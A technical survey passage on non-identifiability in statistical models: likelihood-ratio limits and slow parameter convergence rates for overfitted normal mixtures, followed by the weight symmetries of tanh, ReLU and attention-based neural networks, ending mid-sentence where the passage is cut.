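which is close to $e^{-(\mu-\mu')^2/2}$ when both means are large and positive. It is 0.61 for means of 3 and 4, but only 0.01 for means of 3 and 6. As Zhang and Volgushev (2025), in *On a surprising behavior of the likelihood ratio test*, explain, Hartigan restricted $\mu$ to $K$ well-separated values. These give $K$ nearly independent normal variables, and the square of the largest grows like $2\log K$. An unbounded range has room for any number of separated means, so no finite bound holds.

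Hartigan also conjectured that the growth is of order $\log\log n$. Bickel and Chernoff proved this in 1993 for the quadratic approximation, and Liu and Shao proved it in 2004 for the statistic itself. A rough argument gives the same order. The variance of $r_\mu(X)$ comes mainly from observations near $2\mu$, and the largest of $n$ standard normal observations is about $\sqrt{2\log n}$, so when $\mu$ is above about $\sqrt{(\log n)/2}$ the sample contains almost none of these observations. The remaining range of $\mu$ has length of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ and holds about that many independent directions. The largest of $m$ independent squared standard normals is about $2\log m$, which here gives $2\log\sqrt{\log n}=\log\log n$.

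Liu and Shao's limit law for the statistic $\lambda_n$ is

$$P\big(\lambda_n-\log\log n+\log(2\pi^2)\le x\big)\to\exp(-e^{-x/2}).$$

A test at the 5% level should then reject a single normal when $\lambda_n$ exceeds $\log\log n+2.96$, which is 4.9 for a thousand observations and 6.0 for a billion. This threshold grows without bound as $n$ increases, but it rises by only about 1 over the whole range of practical sample sizes.

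Simulations have not shown this growth. Bohning, Dietz and colleagues (1994), in *The distribution of the likelihood ratio for mixtures of densities*, compared one normal with a mixture of two when the variance is known but the mean under the null hypothesis is not. Their simulated 95th percentile fell from 3.50 with 100 observations to 2.37 with 1,000 and 2.23 with 10,000, and they extrapolated to a limit of 1.89. This is good evidence against 5.99, the value that counting parameters gives (the chi-squared percentile for two degrees of freedom). It is poor evidence that the limit is finite, because $\log\log n$ rises only from 1.5 to 2.2 over these sample sizes. Bohning and colleagues also used the EM algorithm, which converges slowly when components nearly coincide. They acknowledged that missing the highest peak of the likelihood would lower their percentiles, but thought the effect negligible.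 Azaïs, Gassiat and Mercadier (2006), in *Asymptotic distribution and local power of the log-likelihood ratio test for mixtures*, cite later work in which the simulated distribution depended heavily on the algorithm's stopping rule.

The fitted mean behaves as oddly as the statistic. Shi and Drton prove that, for data from $N(0,1)$, the absolute value of the estimate of $\mu$ is in the limit uniformly distributed over the interval

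$$\Big[\,2\sqrt{\log\log\log n},\ \sqrt{(\log n)/2}-2\sqrt{\log\log n}\,\Big].$$

The estimate does not converge, because there is no single value for it to converge to. This result is asymptotic, though, and the lower end of the interval exceeds the upper end until $n$ reaches about $10^{39}$.

### A limit for bounded means

If $\mu$ must lie in a bounded interval, only a limited number of nearly independent directions fit inside, and the statistic converges. Dacunha-Castelle and Gassiat found the limit in *Testing in locally conic models, and application to mixture models* (1997) and treated tests for larger numbers of components in *Testing the order of a model using locally conic parametrization* (1999). They describe each density near the true one by a distance and a direction. In the example, the direction is

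$$d_\mu(x)=\frac{r_\mu(x)-1}{\sqrt{e^{\mu^2}-1}},$$

the distance is $\varepsilon=a\sqrt{e^{\mu^2}-1}$, and the density is $N(x;0,1)\,(1+\varepsilon\,d_\mu(x))$. Along any one direction the model is an ordinary one-parameter model that starts at the boundary $\varepsilon=0$. All the non-identifiability sits in the direction, which has no effect when $\varepsilon=0$.

The limit of the statistic is $\big(\sup_\mu Z(\mu)\big)^2$, where $Z$ is a Gaussian process with variance 1 and the correlation $\rho$ above. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values are jointly normal. As $\mu$ approaches zero, $d_\mu(x)$ tends to $x$ from the right and to $-x$ from the left, so $Z(\mu)$ tends to a standard normal variable $W$ from the right and to $-W$ from the left. The supremum is therefore at least $|W|$, and the limit is at least $W^2$, which is chi-squared with one degree of freedom. The limit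 is usually larger than $W^2$. Its distribution depends on the allowed range of means, so a table of critical values for one range is wrong for another.

Allowing a wider range of means also weakens the likelihood-ratio test. Azaïs and colleagues study alternatives that approach $N(0,1)$ at the rate $n^{-1/2}$, the usual scale for comparing tests. If the mean is unbounded, the test in the limit rejects $N(0,1)$ no more often under these alternatives than when $N(0,1)$ is true. For a very large dataset with a suspected small contamination far from the main body, they recommend a test based on moments or goodness of fit instead. With a moderate bound on the means, the likelihood-ratio test generally does better than those tests.

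Zhang and Volgushev showed that bounding the means does not always keep the test statistic from diverging, although for many years it had seemed enough. They studied tests in which the alternative is a mixture of any number of normals, even infinitely many, with means in a bounded interval. The statistic converges if the true mixture has finitely many components and diverges if it has infinitely many. For example, if the true means are spread uniformly between $-1$ and 1, one can tilt their distribution by a polynomial of any degree $K$. This gives $K$ independent directions and a chi-squared variable with $K$ degrees of freedom, and $K$ has no upper limit. If the true means take only finitely many values, there are only finitely many independent tilts.

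Universal inference, which Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan introduced in 2020, does not need the limiting distribution. It estimates the mixture on one part of the data and computes the likelihood ratio on the rest. If the data come from a single normal, this ratio has an expected value of at most 1 for every $n$. Rejecting when twice its logarithm exceeds $2\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 5.99 for $\alpha=0.05$, therefore gives a false alarm with probability at most $\alpha$. Shi and Drton analysed this test for the crossing-lines model. With equal parts, the statistic drifts down like $-\log\log n$ under a single normal, since a mean that fits one half of the sample by chance has no advantage on the other half. Despite the splitting, the test detects departures of order $\sqrt{(\log\log n)/n}$, the same order as the ordinary likelihood-ratio test.

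### Why surplus means are learned at the rate $n^{-1/4}$

Now let both means vary while the variances stay fixed at 1, and suppose again that the truth is $N(0,1)$. The fit can split the single true component into two halves with means $-\delta$ and $\delta$. A Taylor expansion gives

$$\tfrac12N(x;-\delta,1)+\tfrac12N(x;\delta,1)= N(x;0,1)+\frac{\delta^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2}{\partial\mu^2}N(x;\mu,1)\Big|_{\mu=0}+O(\delta^4).$$

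The first-order terms cancel because the two means move in opposite directions. For the same reason, the split mixture has the correct mean, 0, but its variance is $1+\delta^2$ instead of 1. A sample variance has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$, so we cannot rule out a split with $\delta^2$ of that size. The error in the means is therefore of order $n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 observations, the standard error of the variance is 0.014, and $\delta$ can be as large as about 0.12.

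Unequal weights do not make displaced means harder to detect. If the fitted components have weights $\pi_j$ and means $\mu_j$, their second moment exceeds the true one by $\sum_j\pi_j\mu_j^2$, which is zero only if every component with positive weight has mean 0. This sum is also a sensible measure of the error because it weights each squared mean by $\pi_j$, so the arbitrary mean of an empty component contributes nothing.

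This measure is a Wasserstein distance, from optimal transport. Let $G$ be the distribution that puts weight $\pi_j$ on each parameter value $\theta_j$, and let $G_0$ be the corresponding distribution for the truth. Then $W_r(G,G_0)^r$ is the smallest possible sum of $qt^r$ over the moves that turn $G$ into $G_0$, where each move shifts a weight $q$ over a distance $t$. In the example, $W_2^2=\sum_j\pi_j\mu_j^2$. Since the data determine this sum to within about $n^{-1/2}$, they determine $W_2$ to within about $n^{-1/4}$. A surplus component that stays at a fixed distance from the true mean must have a weight of order $n^{-1/2}$.

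Chen's *Optimal Rate of Convergence for Finite Mixture Models* (1995) established the rate $n^{-1/4}$ for a broad class of mixtures with one parameter per component. The result requires what Chen called strong identifiability, which extends the linear independence condition of Yakowitz and Spragins. The component densities and their first and second derivatives with respect to the parameter must together be linearly independent. Second derivatives matter because the first derivatives can cancel, as in the split above.

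### A free variance makes it worse

Normal densities whose means and variances both vary fail Chen's condition. Writing $v$ for the variance, they satisfy

$$\frac{\partial^2}{\partial\mu^2}N(x;\mu,v)=2\,\frac{\partial}{\partial v}N(x;\mu,v).$$

This is the heat equation, which describes how a concentration of heat spreads out over time. Splitting a component and pushing the halves apart by $\delta$ has the same leading effect as increasing the variance by $\delta^2$. The fit can therefore hide the split by reducing both variances by $\delta^2$:

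$$\tfrac12N(-\delta,\,1-\delta^2)+\tfrac12N(\delta,\,1-\delta^2).$$

This mixture has mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, like $N(0,1)$. They first differ in the fourth moment, which is $3-2\delta^4$ for the mixture instead of 3. A split can now go undetected with $\delta^4$ of order $n^{-1/2}$, so $\delta$ can be of order $n^{-1/8}$. The variances are then off by $\delta^2$, which is of order $n^{-1/4}$.

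Suppose we recognise a split of a given size when a moment is two standard errors from its value under $N(0,1)$. The standard error of the sample fourth moment, corrected for the variance, is about $\sqrt{24/n}$.

| Means of the two halves | Observations needed, variances fixed at 1 | Observations needed, variances free |
|---|---:|---:|
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 128 | about 6,100 |
| −0.25 and 0.25 | 2,048 | about 1.6 million |

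Halving the separation multiplies the required sample by 16 if the variances are fixed and by 256 if they are free.

Ho and Nguyen (2015), in *Identifiability and optimal rates of convergence for parameters of multiple types*, used polynomial equations to study whether a split with unequal weights and variances could match the fourth moment as well. Each further order of the expansion that must cancel adds one equation in the weights and in the shifts of the means and variances. They define $\bar r$ as the lowest order at which the equations have only trivial solutions, and prove that the fitted parameters converge at the rate $n^{-1/(2\bar r)}$, up to a logarithmic factor. With one surplus component, $\bar r=4$, so no split cancels more orders than the simple one above. With two, $\bar r=6$ and the rate falls to $n^{-1/12}$. For three or more, only the bound $\bar r\ge7$ is known.

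The theorem assumes that the means and variances lie within fixed bounds and that every fitted weight exceeds a fixed positive constant. A surplus component therefore cannot become empty and has to merge with a true one. Small variances need some control because the likelihood is otherwise unbounded. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2007), in *Inference for normal mixtures in mean and variance*, showed that a penalty on very small variances can replace the fixed bound. The penalised estimate converges to the truth even if the fit has surplus components.

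Ho and Nguyen (2016) later generalised the calculation in *Singularity structures and impacts on parameter estimation in finite mixtures of distributions*. They gave each true parameter a singularity level $\ell$, for which the estimate converges at the rate $n^{-1/(2(\ell+1))}$. At level 0, the Fisher matrix is invertible and the rate is the usual $n^{-1/2}$. A normal mixture with one surplus component has level 3, which gives the rate $n^{-1/8}$. The Fisher matrix is degenerate at every level above 0, so its degeneracy alone does not determine how slowly the estimate converges.

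### Fixed truths and worst cases

The rates so far are pointwise, meaning that the true distribution stays fixed as $n$ grows and the constant in front of the rate may depend on that distribution. A minimax rate is instead for the worst-case true distribution at each sample size, and this distribution may move closer to a smaller model as $n$ increases. The difference matters in practice because an analyst with one dataset does not know whether the sample is large enough for a pointwise result to apply.

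Two mixtures with variances fixed at 1 show why the minimax rate is slower. One puts weight $\tfrac12$ on each of the means $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The other puts weight $\tfrac45$ on the mean $-\delta/2$ and $\tfrac15$ on the mean $2\delta$. In both, the means average 0 and have variance $\delta^2$. Their third moments are 0 and $1.5\,\delta^3$, so the data cannot distinguish the mixtures when $\delta^3$ is of order $n^{-1/2}$. Any estimator must then have an error of order $n^{-1/6}$ for at least one of them. The pointwise calculation did not cover this pair because it compared every fit with a single normal, and a mixture with two different means already differs from a single normal in the second moment of the means.

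Heinrich and Kahn (2018), in *Strong identifiability and optimal minimax rates for finite mixture estimation*, proved the general result. Near a truth with $m_0$ components, the minimax rate for a fit with $m$ components is

$$n^{-1/(4(m-m_0)+2)},$$

which is $n^{-1/6}$ for one surplus component and $n^{-1/10}$ for two. This corrected Chen's paper, which had put forward $n^{-1/4}$ as the best rate. Chen's rate survives as a pointwise one. As *Uniform Convergence Rates for Maximum Likelihood Estimation under Two-Component Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020) points out, the constant in front of it can be arbitrarily large, depending on the true mixture. The same paper cites Wu and Yang's minimax rate for $K$ normals with a common unknown variance, $n^{-1/(4K)}$. For two components that is $n^{-1/8}$.

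Heinrich and Kahn show that some estimators achieve a pointwise rate of $n^{-1/2}$, faster than $n^{-1/4}$, for every fixed finite mixture. One way is to estimate the number of components first and then fit a mixture of that size. For a fixed true mixture, the first step gives the right number once the sample is large enough, and the remaining problem is regular. The sample required may be enormous if the true mixture is close to one with fewer components, so this result does not contradict the minimax rate.

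### Fast densities, slow parameters

Nguyen and Wei (2026), in *Optimal transport based theory for latent structured models*, bring these results into one framework. It separates the estimation of the density, which is fast, from the recovery of the parameters, which may be slow. The link between them is an inverse bound:

$$W_r(G,G_0)^r\le C\,V(p_G,p_{G_0}),$$

where $V$ is the total variation distance, half the area between the two density curves. For normal mixtures with bounded parameters, standard methods estimate the density with an error of order $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors, even when the fit has surplus components. Inserting this into the bound gives a parameter error of order $n^{-1/(2r)}$. The exponent $r$ is the order of the first term in the expansion that cannot cancel, and halving the parameter error takes $4^r$ times as much data.

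| Normal mixture | $r$ | Parameter rate | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct number of components, fixed truth | 1 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |
| One surplus, variances known, fixed truth | 2 | $n^{-1/4}$ | 16 times |
| One surplus, variances known, worst nearby truth | 3 | $n^{-1/6}$ | 64 times |
| One surplus, variances free, fixed truth | 4 | $n^{-1/8}$ | 256 times |
| Two surplus, variances free, fixed truth | 6 | $n^{-1/12}$ | 4,096 times |

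The gap between the two kinds of error is large at ordinary sample sizes. With $n=10{,}000$, $n^{-1/8}$ is about 0.32. Splitting $N(0,1)$ into two equally weighted components with means at plus and minus this value and variance 0.9 lowers the density's peak by only 0.001, from 0.399 to 0.398. The split hardly affects predictions of new observations, but an analyst who interprets the components as two groups of people would be describing groups that do not exist.

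The inverse bound also needs bounded parameters, for much the same reason as the likelihood-ratio limit. A component with a tiny weight $a$ at a distant mean $\mu$ changes the density by at most $a$ in total variation, but it adds $a|\mu|^r$ to the transport cost. Since $\mu$ can grow without limit, no constant $C$ works in every case. The number of components also needs a bound. Without one, the minimax rate for estimating the distribution of the means is $(\log n)^{-1/2}$, so halving the error requires raising the sample size to its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

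If the surplus components merge with true ones, combining them explicitly can recover the lost convergence speed. *Dendrogram of mixing measures* (2024) starts from a fit with too many normals and combines its components step by step into a tree. This restores the rate $n^{-1/2}$ for the quantities of interest, but Nguyen and Wei note that the guarantee is again pointwise. The minimax rate for normal mixtures with surplus components and freely varying means and variances remains unknown.

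## From 1990: which weight settings of a layered network compute the same function

The hidden units of a network can be relabelled just like the components of a mixture, and the choice of activation function can add further symmetries. Consider a network with one input and one layer of $H$ tanh units,

$$f(x,w)=a_0+\sum_{j=1}^{H}a_j\tanh(b_jx+c_j),$$

which has $3H+1$ weights, counting biases. Swapping two units together with their weights only reorders the sum. Since $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$, reversing the signs of $a_j$, $b_j$ and $c_j$ together changes nothing either. For example, $2\tanh(3x+1)$ and $-2\tanh(-3x-1)$ are the same function.

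The search for such symmetries began with a 1990 paper by Robert Hecht-Nielsen. It described a cone that contains a permuted copy of every weight setting but, as Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, report, fills only $1/H$ of the weight space. Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993), in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, then studied permutations and sign flips together. A layer of $H$ tanh units has $H!\,2^H$ combinations of them. For 10 units, that is

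$$10!\times2^{10}=3{,}715{,}891{,}200.$$

None of these transformations changes the length of the weight vector, so all the copies of a setting lie on one sphere. A search for good weights needs to cover only a region that contains one copy of each setting, such as the region where $b_1>b_2>\dots>b_H>0$. With 10 units, this region is about one part in 3.7 billion of the whole space.

### Reducible networks

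A network is reducible if fewer hidden units could compute the same function, and irreducible otherwise. Sussmann proved in 1992 that when two irreducible tanh networks compute the same function, permutations and sign flips of the hidden units turn one into the other. An irreducible network with ten hidden units therefore has 3,715,891,200 weight settings that compute the same function, and each is an isolated point in parameter space.

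Sussmann also showed that a network is reducible exactly when at least one of four conditions holds. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) describes the equivalent settings that each condition creates.

| Condition | Resulting freedom |
|---|---|
| $a_j=0$ | $b_j$ and $c_j$ can take any values |
| $b_j=0$, so the unit is constant | only $a_0+a_j\tanh(c_j)$ matters |
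| $(b_i,c_i)=(b_j,c_j)$ | only $a_i+a_j$ matters |
| $(b_i,c_i)=-(b_j,c_j)$ | only $a_i-a_j$ matters |

As with normal mixtures, the uniqueness result depends on linear independence. If two networks compute the same function, their difference is a combination of tanh units and a constant that equals zero for every $x$. We need to show that the units cannot cancel in this way if none is constant and no two are equal up to sign.

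One proof lets $x$ be a complex number. The function $\tanh(z)$ becomes infinite at $z=i\pi/2$, so $\tanh(bx+c)$ becomes infinite at a point, called a pole, whose distance from the real line is $\pi/(2|b|)$. The unit with the largest $|b|$ has the pole closest to the real line. Units with the same $|b|$ have poles at different points because they differ in $c/b$. No other term is infinite at this pole and could cancel it, so the unit's coefficient must be zero. Repeating the argument removes the units one at a time. Every unit in one irreducible network must therefore match a unit in the other, up to sign.

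### One true unit represented by two

Suppose the true function is $2\tanh(x)$ and the model has two hidden units, hence seven weights. Apart from swaps and sign flips, three sets of weights give the true function:

- Both units compute $\tanh(x)$, and their output weights satisfy $a_1+a_2=2$. These settings form a line.
- Unit 1 does all the work and $a_2=0$. The values of $b_2$ and $c_2$ are free, which gives a plane.
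- Unit 1 does all the work, unit 2 is constant because $b_2=0$, and the output bias $a_0=-a_2\tanh(c_2)$ cancels it. The values of $a_2$ and $c_2$ are free, which gives a curved surface.

The line is infinitely long because output weights can be negative. The pairs $(0.5,1.5)$, $(-3,5)$ and $(1000,-998)$, for example, all represent the same function. The corresponding set in a mixture is a finite segment, because two coinciding components share a positive total weight and neither can have a negative weight.

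An idle unit connects the relabelled copies, just as an empty mixture component does. Unit 2 can move along the plane to $b_2=1$ and $c_2=0$, then take over the output weight along the line. Farrugia-Roberts proved that such moves connect all the settings of a reducible function by paths of straight segments. Seven segments are enough if the function needs at most half of the available units. For a ten-unit model, the billions of isolated points therefore become one connected set when the true function needs only nine units.

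Sorting the units and fixing their signs is enough to test whether two irreducible networks are equivalent. This fails for reducible networks, because the splits $(0.5,1.5)$ and $(-3,5)$ would still give different weights. Farrugia-Roberts first absorbs constant units into the output bias, merges units that are equal up to sign, and sets the leftover weights to zero. With this step added, two networks compute the same function exactly when the procedure gives the same weights for both.

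### When the Fisher matrix is singular

Active learning methods choose the inputs at which to collect new training data, and many use the Fisher information matrix to do so. Fukumizu pointed out in *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons* (1995) that this matrix can be singular for a neural network, and derived the condition under which it is. For a three-layer perceptron, which has an input layer, one hidden layer and an output layer, the matrix is singular exactly when a network with fewer hidden units could compute the same function.

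With Gaussian noise of variance 1, a small change of the weights in direction $v$ changes the output in proportion to $v\cdot\nabla f$, and

$$v^{\top}I(w)\,v=\mathbb{E}_x\big(v\cdot\nabla f(x,w)\big)^2.$$

The matrix is therefore singular exactly when some direction leaves every output unchanged to first order. The derivatives of the tanh network are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_0}=1,\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}=\tanh(z_j),\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}=a_j\,x\,\mathrm{sech}^2(z_j),\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial c_j}=a_j\,\mathrm{sech}^2(z_j),$$

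where $z_j=b_jx+c_j$. Each condition for reducibility produces a direction of this kind. If $a_j=0$, the derivatives in $b_j$ and $c_j$ vanish. If $b_j=0$, the derivative in $a_j$ is constant, so the output bias can cancel it. If two units are equal up to sign, so are the derivatives in their output weights.

The converse also follows from the poles. Near its pole $p$, $\tanh(z_j)$ grows like $1/(x-p)$ and $\mathrm{sech}^2(z_j)$ like $1/(x-p)^2$. If a combination contains $(\beta+\gamma x)\,\mathrm{sech}^2(z_j)$ with real $\beta$ and $\gamma$, the faster growth disappears only if $\beta+\gamma p=0$. Since $p$ is not real, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ must both be zero. The coefficient of $\tanh(z_j)$ must then be zero too. An irreducible network therefore has no direction that leaves the function unchanged to first order.

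A tanh network thus has a surplus unit exactly when it has a continuum of true parameters, and exactly when its Fisher matrix is singular. In the toy model $N(w^2,1)$, by contrast, the Fisher matrix is singular at $w=0$ even though no other parameter gives the same distribution.

Reducible settings have zero volume in weight space, so randomly drawn weights are practically never reducible. But they can be close enough to a reducible setting to be hard to estimate. Suppose the two units compute $\tanh(x)$ and $\tanh(1.1x)$, and the inputs are standard normal. Raising one output weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 changes the function by only about 0.001 in mean square. With noise of variance 1, detecting this change at two standard errors takes about 4,000 observations, even if we know all the other weights.

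### Surplus units and the likelihood ratio

Hartigan's result that the likelihood-ratio statistic for normal mixtures has no finite limit also has a counterpart for networks. In *Likelihood Ratio of Unidentifiable Models and Multilayer Neural Networks*, Fukumizu studied the largest gain in log-likelihood that a tanh network can achieve over the true function, which is half the usual test statistic. If the network has at least one surplus unit, the probability that this gain exceeds any fixed bound tends to 1 as the sample grows.

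A unit with a very large input weight $b_j$ is almost a step function. Together with the output bias, it can raise or lower the fitted function for only the $k$ leftmost observations. If each noise term has variance 1 and those of the $k$ observations sum to $S_k$, fitting them raises the log-likelihood by $S_k^2/(2k)$. For any fixed $k$ this gain is half a chi-squared variable, but the step can come after any $k$, so the best fit achieves the maximum over $k$, which grows like $\log\log n$.

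With two surplus units, the growth is much faster. The difference of two steep steps is a spike, which can be narrow enough to pass through one observation without affecting the others. The largest of $n$ normal noise terms is about $\sqrt{2\log n}$, so fitting the observation with that noise term exactly gains half the term's square, or about $\log n$.

Fukumizu proved a $\log n$ lower bound for a broad class of noise distributions, including the binary outcomes of classification. The proof divides the inputs into $n^\gamma$ intervals, with $\gamma$ below $1/11$, and considers one spike for each. Spikes on different intervals fit unrelated parts of the noise, so the fit can use the best of $n^\gamma$ almost independent directions. For some constant $\delta>0$, the probability of a gain above $\delta\log n$ therefore does not tend to zero. Both results rely on weights that can grow without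 limit, much as Hartigan's relied on an unrestricted mean.

A spike can mislead model selection at realistic sample sizes. With 10,000 observations, the largest noise term is typically about 4, so one spike raises the log-likelihood by about 8. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) has a penalty of 1 per parameter, or 6 for two extra units, so it would usually favor the larger network even if the extra units fit only noise. The BIC penalty of $\tfrac62\log n$, about 28, would rule out this spike.

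### What surplus directions make possible

The freedom to place a step anywhere also helps when there is a real pattern to learn. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, proved that if the average of $Y$ depends on $X$ at all, the best-fitting network has a smaller mean squared error than the best constant prediction. The theorem covers networks with sigmoid-shaped units when $X$ has a density, and ReLU networks whose last hidden layer has at least two units.

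The proof first shows that if the average of $Y$ varies with $X$, then its average over some half-space of inputs differs from its average over the rest. A steep unit approximates the indicator of that half-space, and the output weight and bias then adjust the predictions to the average on each side.

The second theorem concerns smooth models that are identifiable in a strong sense. Suppose some parameter $\theta_0$ gives a constant function, the Fisher matrix is invertible at $\theta_0$, and only parameters close to $\theta_0$ give nearly the same function. Then, under mild further conditions, the model's best fit to some non-constant relationship is a constant.

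Logistic regression illustrates the difference. Let $X$ be standard normal, and let $Y$ equal 1 with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ when $|X|>0.674$ and with probability $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ otherwise. Each case covers half the inputs. For small $\varepsilon$, the best logistic curve in squared error is the constant $\tfrac12$. A slight slope cannot capture a symmetric pattern, and a steep curve would predict probabilities near 0 and 1, far from the true ones.

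Now add an output weight and bias, which turns the logistic curve into a network with one hidden unit:

$$f(x)=\gamma+\delta\,\frac{e^{\alpha+\beta x}}{1+e^{\alpha+\beta x}}.$$

This network can place a small step at $-0.674$ and predict the average on each side, $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ to the left and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon/3$ to the right. This captures a third of the variation that $X$ can explain. When $\delta=0$ and $\gamma=\tfrac12$, the network computes the constant $\tfrac12$ for every $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so a small $\delta$ adds a small step at the position $\alpha$ and $\beta$ specify.

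Chatterjee and Sudijono conclude that non-identifiability distinguishes networks from standard parametric models. They prove that a smooth model must be non-identifiable to have this learning property, but not that non-identifiability is sufficient. For example, replacing $\beta$ with a product $\beta_1\beta_2$ makes logistic regression non-identifiable, but the model still represents the same functions and fails on the same data. The theorems also concern the best possible fit with unlimited data, not whether training finds it.

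### ReLU networks

In ReLU networks, rescaling creates a continuum of equivalent settings even without a surplus unit. Multiplying a hidden unit's $b_j$ and $c_j$ by any positive factor $\lambda$ and dividing its $a_j$ by $\lambda$ leaves the function unchanged. Each unit can be rescaled independently, so the data can determine one fewer dimension for each hidden unit. A network with one input and 10 hidden units has 31 weights but at most 21 effective dimensions.

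This continuum is easy to remove. We can require the incoming weights and bias of each unit to form a vector of length 1, which fixes the factor $\lambda$. For almost every network with one hidden layer, only permutations then remain. There are exceptions, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=z+\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$. Reversing a unit adds a linear term, and the linear terms of several units may cancel, as in

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-2.$$

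No rescaling or permutation turns one side into the other. Such cancellations require an exact relation between the weights, so they occur with probability zero when the weights are random.

In deeper ReLU networks, additional equivalences can have positive probability. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, use "hidden symmetry" for any equivalence beyond permutation and rescaling, and describe four ways in which one can arise:

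- A unit in a later layer may never be active. Its inputs are outputs of ReLU units and so cannot be negative. If all its incoming weights and its bias are negative, its output is always zero, and small changes to these weights have no effect.
- Two units in consecutive layers may never be active on the same input. The weight between them then makes no difference.
- A later unit may output zero over a region where earlier layers had built up a complicated pattern. The weights that shaped this part of the pattern lose their effect.
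- The outputs of a layer may all lie in a flat subspace. The boundary at which a unit in the next layer switches on can then rotate around its intersection with that subspace.

To estimate how common hidden symmetries are, Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random initialisations for each of several architectures. They computed the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at many random inputs and took the rank of the resulting matrix. The rank estimates the functional dimension, the number of independent ways small weight changes can alter the function. It is at most the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. The table gives the share of networks that reached this maximum when the input dimension equals the width.

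| Hidden layers | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Most of the deeper networks therefore had fewer effective dimensions than rescaling alone would leave. When the input dimension stayed at 5 and only the hidden layers became wider, the share fell slightly, so width alone does not explain the increase in the table.

Permanently inactive units explain part of the effect of width. If the signs of a unit's weights and bias are random, they are all negative with probability 1/64 for a unit with 5 inputs and 1/65,536 for a unit with 15. But in several architectures the functional dimension clustered at values one layer width apart, whereas an inactive unit lowers it by twice the width and a pair that is never active together lowers it by one. This suggests that flattened patterns or flat subspaces are involved, but Grigsby and colleagues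 do not settle on a cause.

The percentages have two limitations. A finite set of inputs can miss a direction that matters only in a small region, so the estimated dimension may be too low. Also, a full functional dimension rules out only continuous hidden symmetries, so a separate equivalent setting may still exist elsewhere in the weight space.

Grigsby and colleagues proved that if no hidden layer of a deep network is narrower than the input, a set of weight settings with positive volume has no hidden symmetries, meaning that the function determines the weights up to permutation and rescaling. Earlier work had shown the same for networks whose layers never widen. In both cases, this does not necessarily hold for most settings.

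### Deep tanh networks and attention

Adding hidden layers to a tanh network does little more than increase the number of equivalent weight settings. A network with two hidden layers of 10 units each has about $1.4\times10^{19}$ combinations of permutations and sign flips that leave its function unchanged. Fefferman and Markel (1993), in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, proved that the function computed by a generic tanh network determines the number of layers, their widths, and the weights up to these transformations.

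The theorem in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* covers only "generic" settings, in which no weight or bias is zero, the biases within a layer differ in absolute value, and certain ratios of weights are not simple fractions. The condition on the biases excludes duplicate units, whose output weights affect the function only through their sum. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, studied the same question for other activation functions. The remaining symmetries depend on the activation function. For example, tanh allows sign flips because it is odd, but it does not allow rescaling.

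Other components of modern networks have continuous symmetries. If a hidden layer has $h$ units and no activation function, we can multiply its incoming weights by any invertible $h\times h$ matrix and its outgoing weights by the inverse without changing the function. This gives $h^2$ free dimensions instead of the $h$ of a ReLU layer. Batch normalisation divides each unit's input by its standard deviation, so a positive rescaling of the incoming weights has no effect, even without a compensating change elsewhere.

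Attention layers, the central component of transformers, contain pairs of linear maps with no activation function between them. An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector of dimension $d$ for each position in the text, and its scores depend only on the products of queries and keys. As Zhao and colleagues describe, we can therefore multiply the query weights by an invertible $d\times d$ matrix and compensate in the key weights, leaving the scores unchanged. The value and output weights have the same freedom. For $d=64$, the two pairs give each head $2\times64^2=8{,}192$ free dimensions. OpenAI's GPT-2 Small has 144 heads of this size, so it has about 1.2 million free dimensions of this kind, or 1% of its 124 million parameters.

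Attention also has discrete symmetries, such as swapping whole heads. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, wrote a compiler that derives the permutations from a model's code by tracking which coordinates must move together. Shortcuts, which add a block's input to its output, impose many such constraints because the input and output must have their coordinates in the same order. The image classifier ResNet-18 has 20 convolutional layers but only 12 sets of channels that can be permuted independently.

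The compiler finds every coordinate permutation that its constraints allow, but not every symmetry of the function. For example, it omits shifts of the key bias. Adding a fixed vector to all the keys changes every score for a given query by the same amount, and the softmax function, which turns scores into attention weights, gives the same weights after such a change. The key bias therefore has no effect on the output.

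### How much smaller the symmetries make a network

Chen and colleagues proved in 1993 that, for tanh networks, every analytic transformation of the weights that preserves the network's function throughout the weight space is a combination of swaps and sign flips. For ReLU networks, the question remained whether permutation and rescaling are the only such symmetries. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) proves that they are, among quasianalytic transformations, for fully connected, convolutional and residual ReLU networks. Quasianalytic transformations are smooth and fully determined by their Taylor series at any one point.

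This is compatible with the hidden symmetries that Grigsby and colleagues found. At settings where a unit is inactive, some weights can change without affecting the function, but no quasianalytic transformation can make these changes there and still preserve the function at all other settings.

Deng and colleagues used the two symmetries to measure the size of a network's function class by its covering number. This is the smallest number of functions in the class such that every other one differs from one of them by at most $\varepsilon$ at every input. Let $S$ be the number of parameters, all bounded in size, and let $H$ be the number of hidden units that can be rescaled independently. If $G$ is the number of permutations, the covering number is at most

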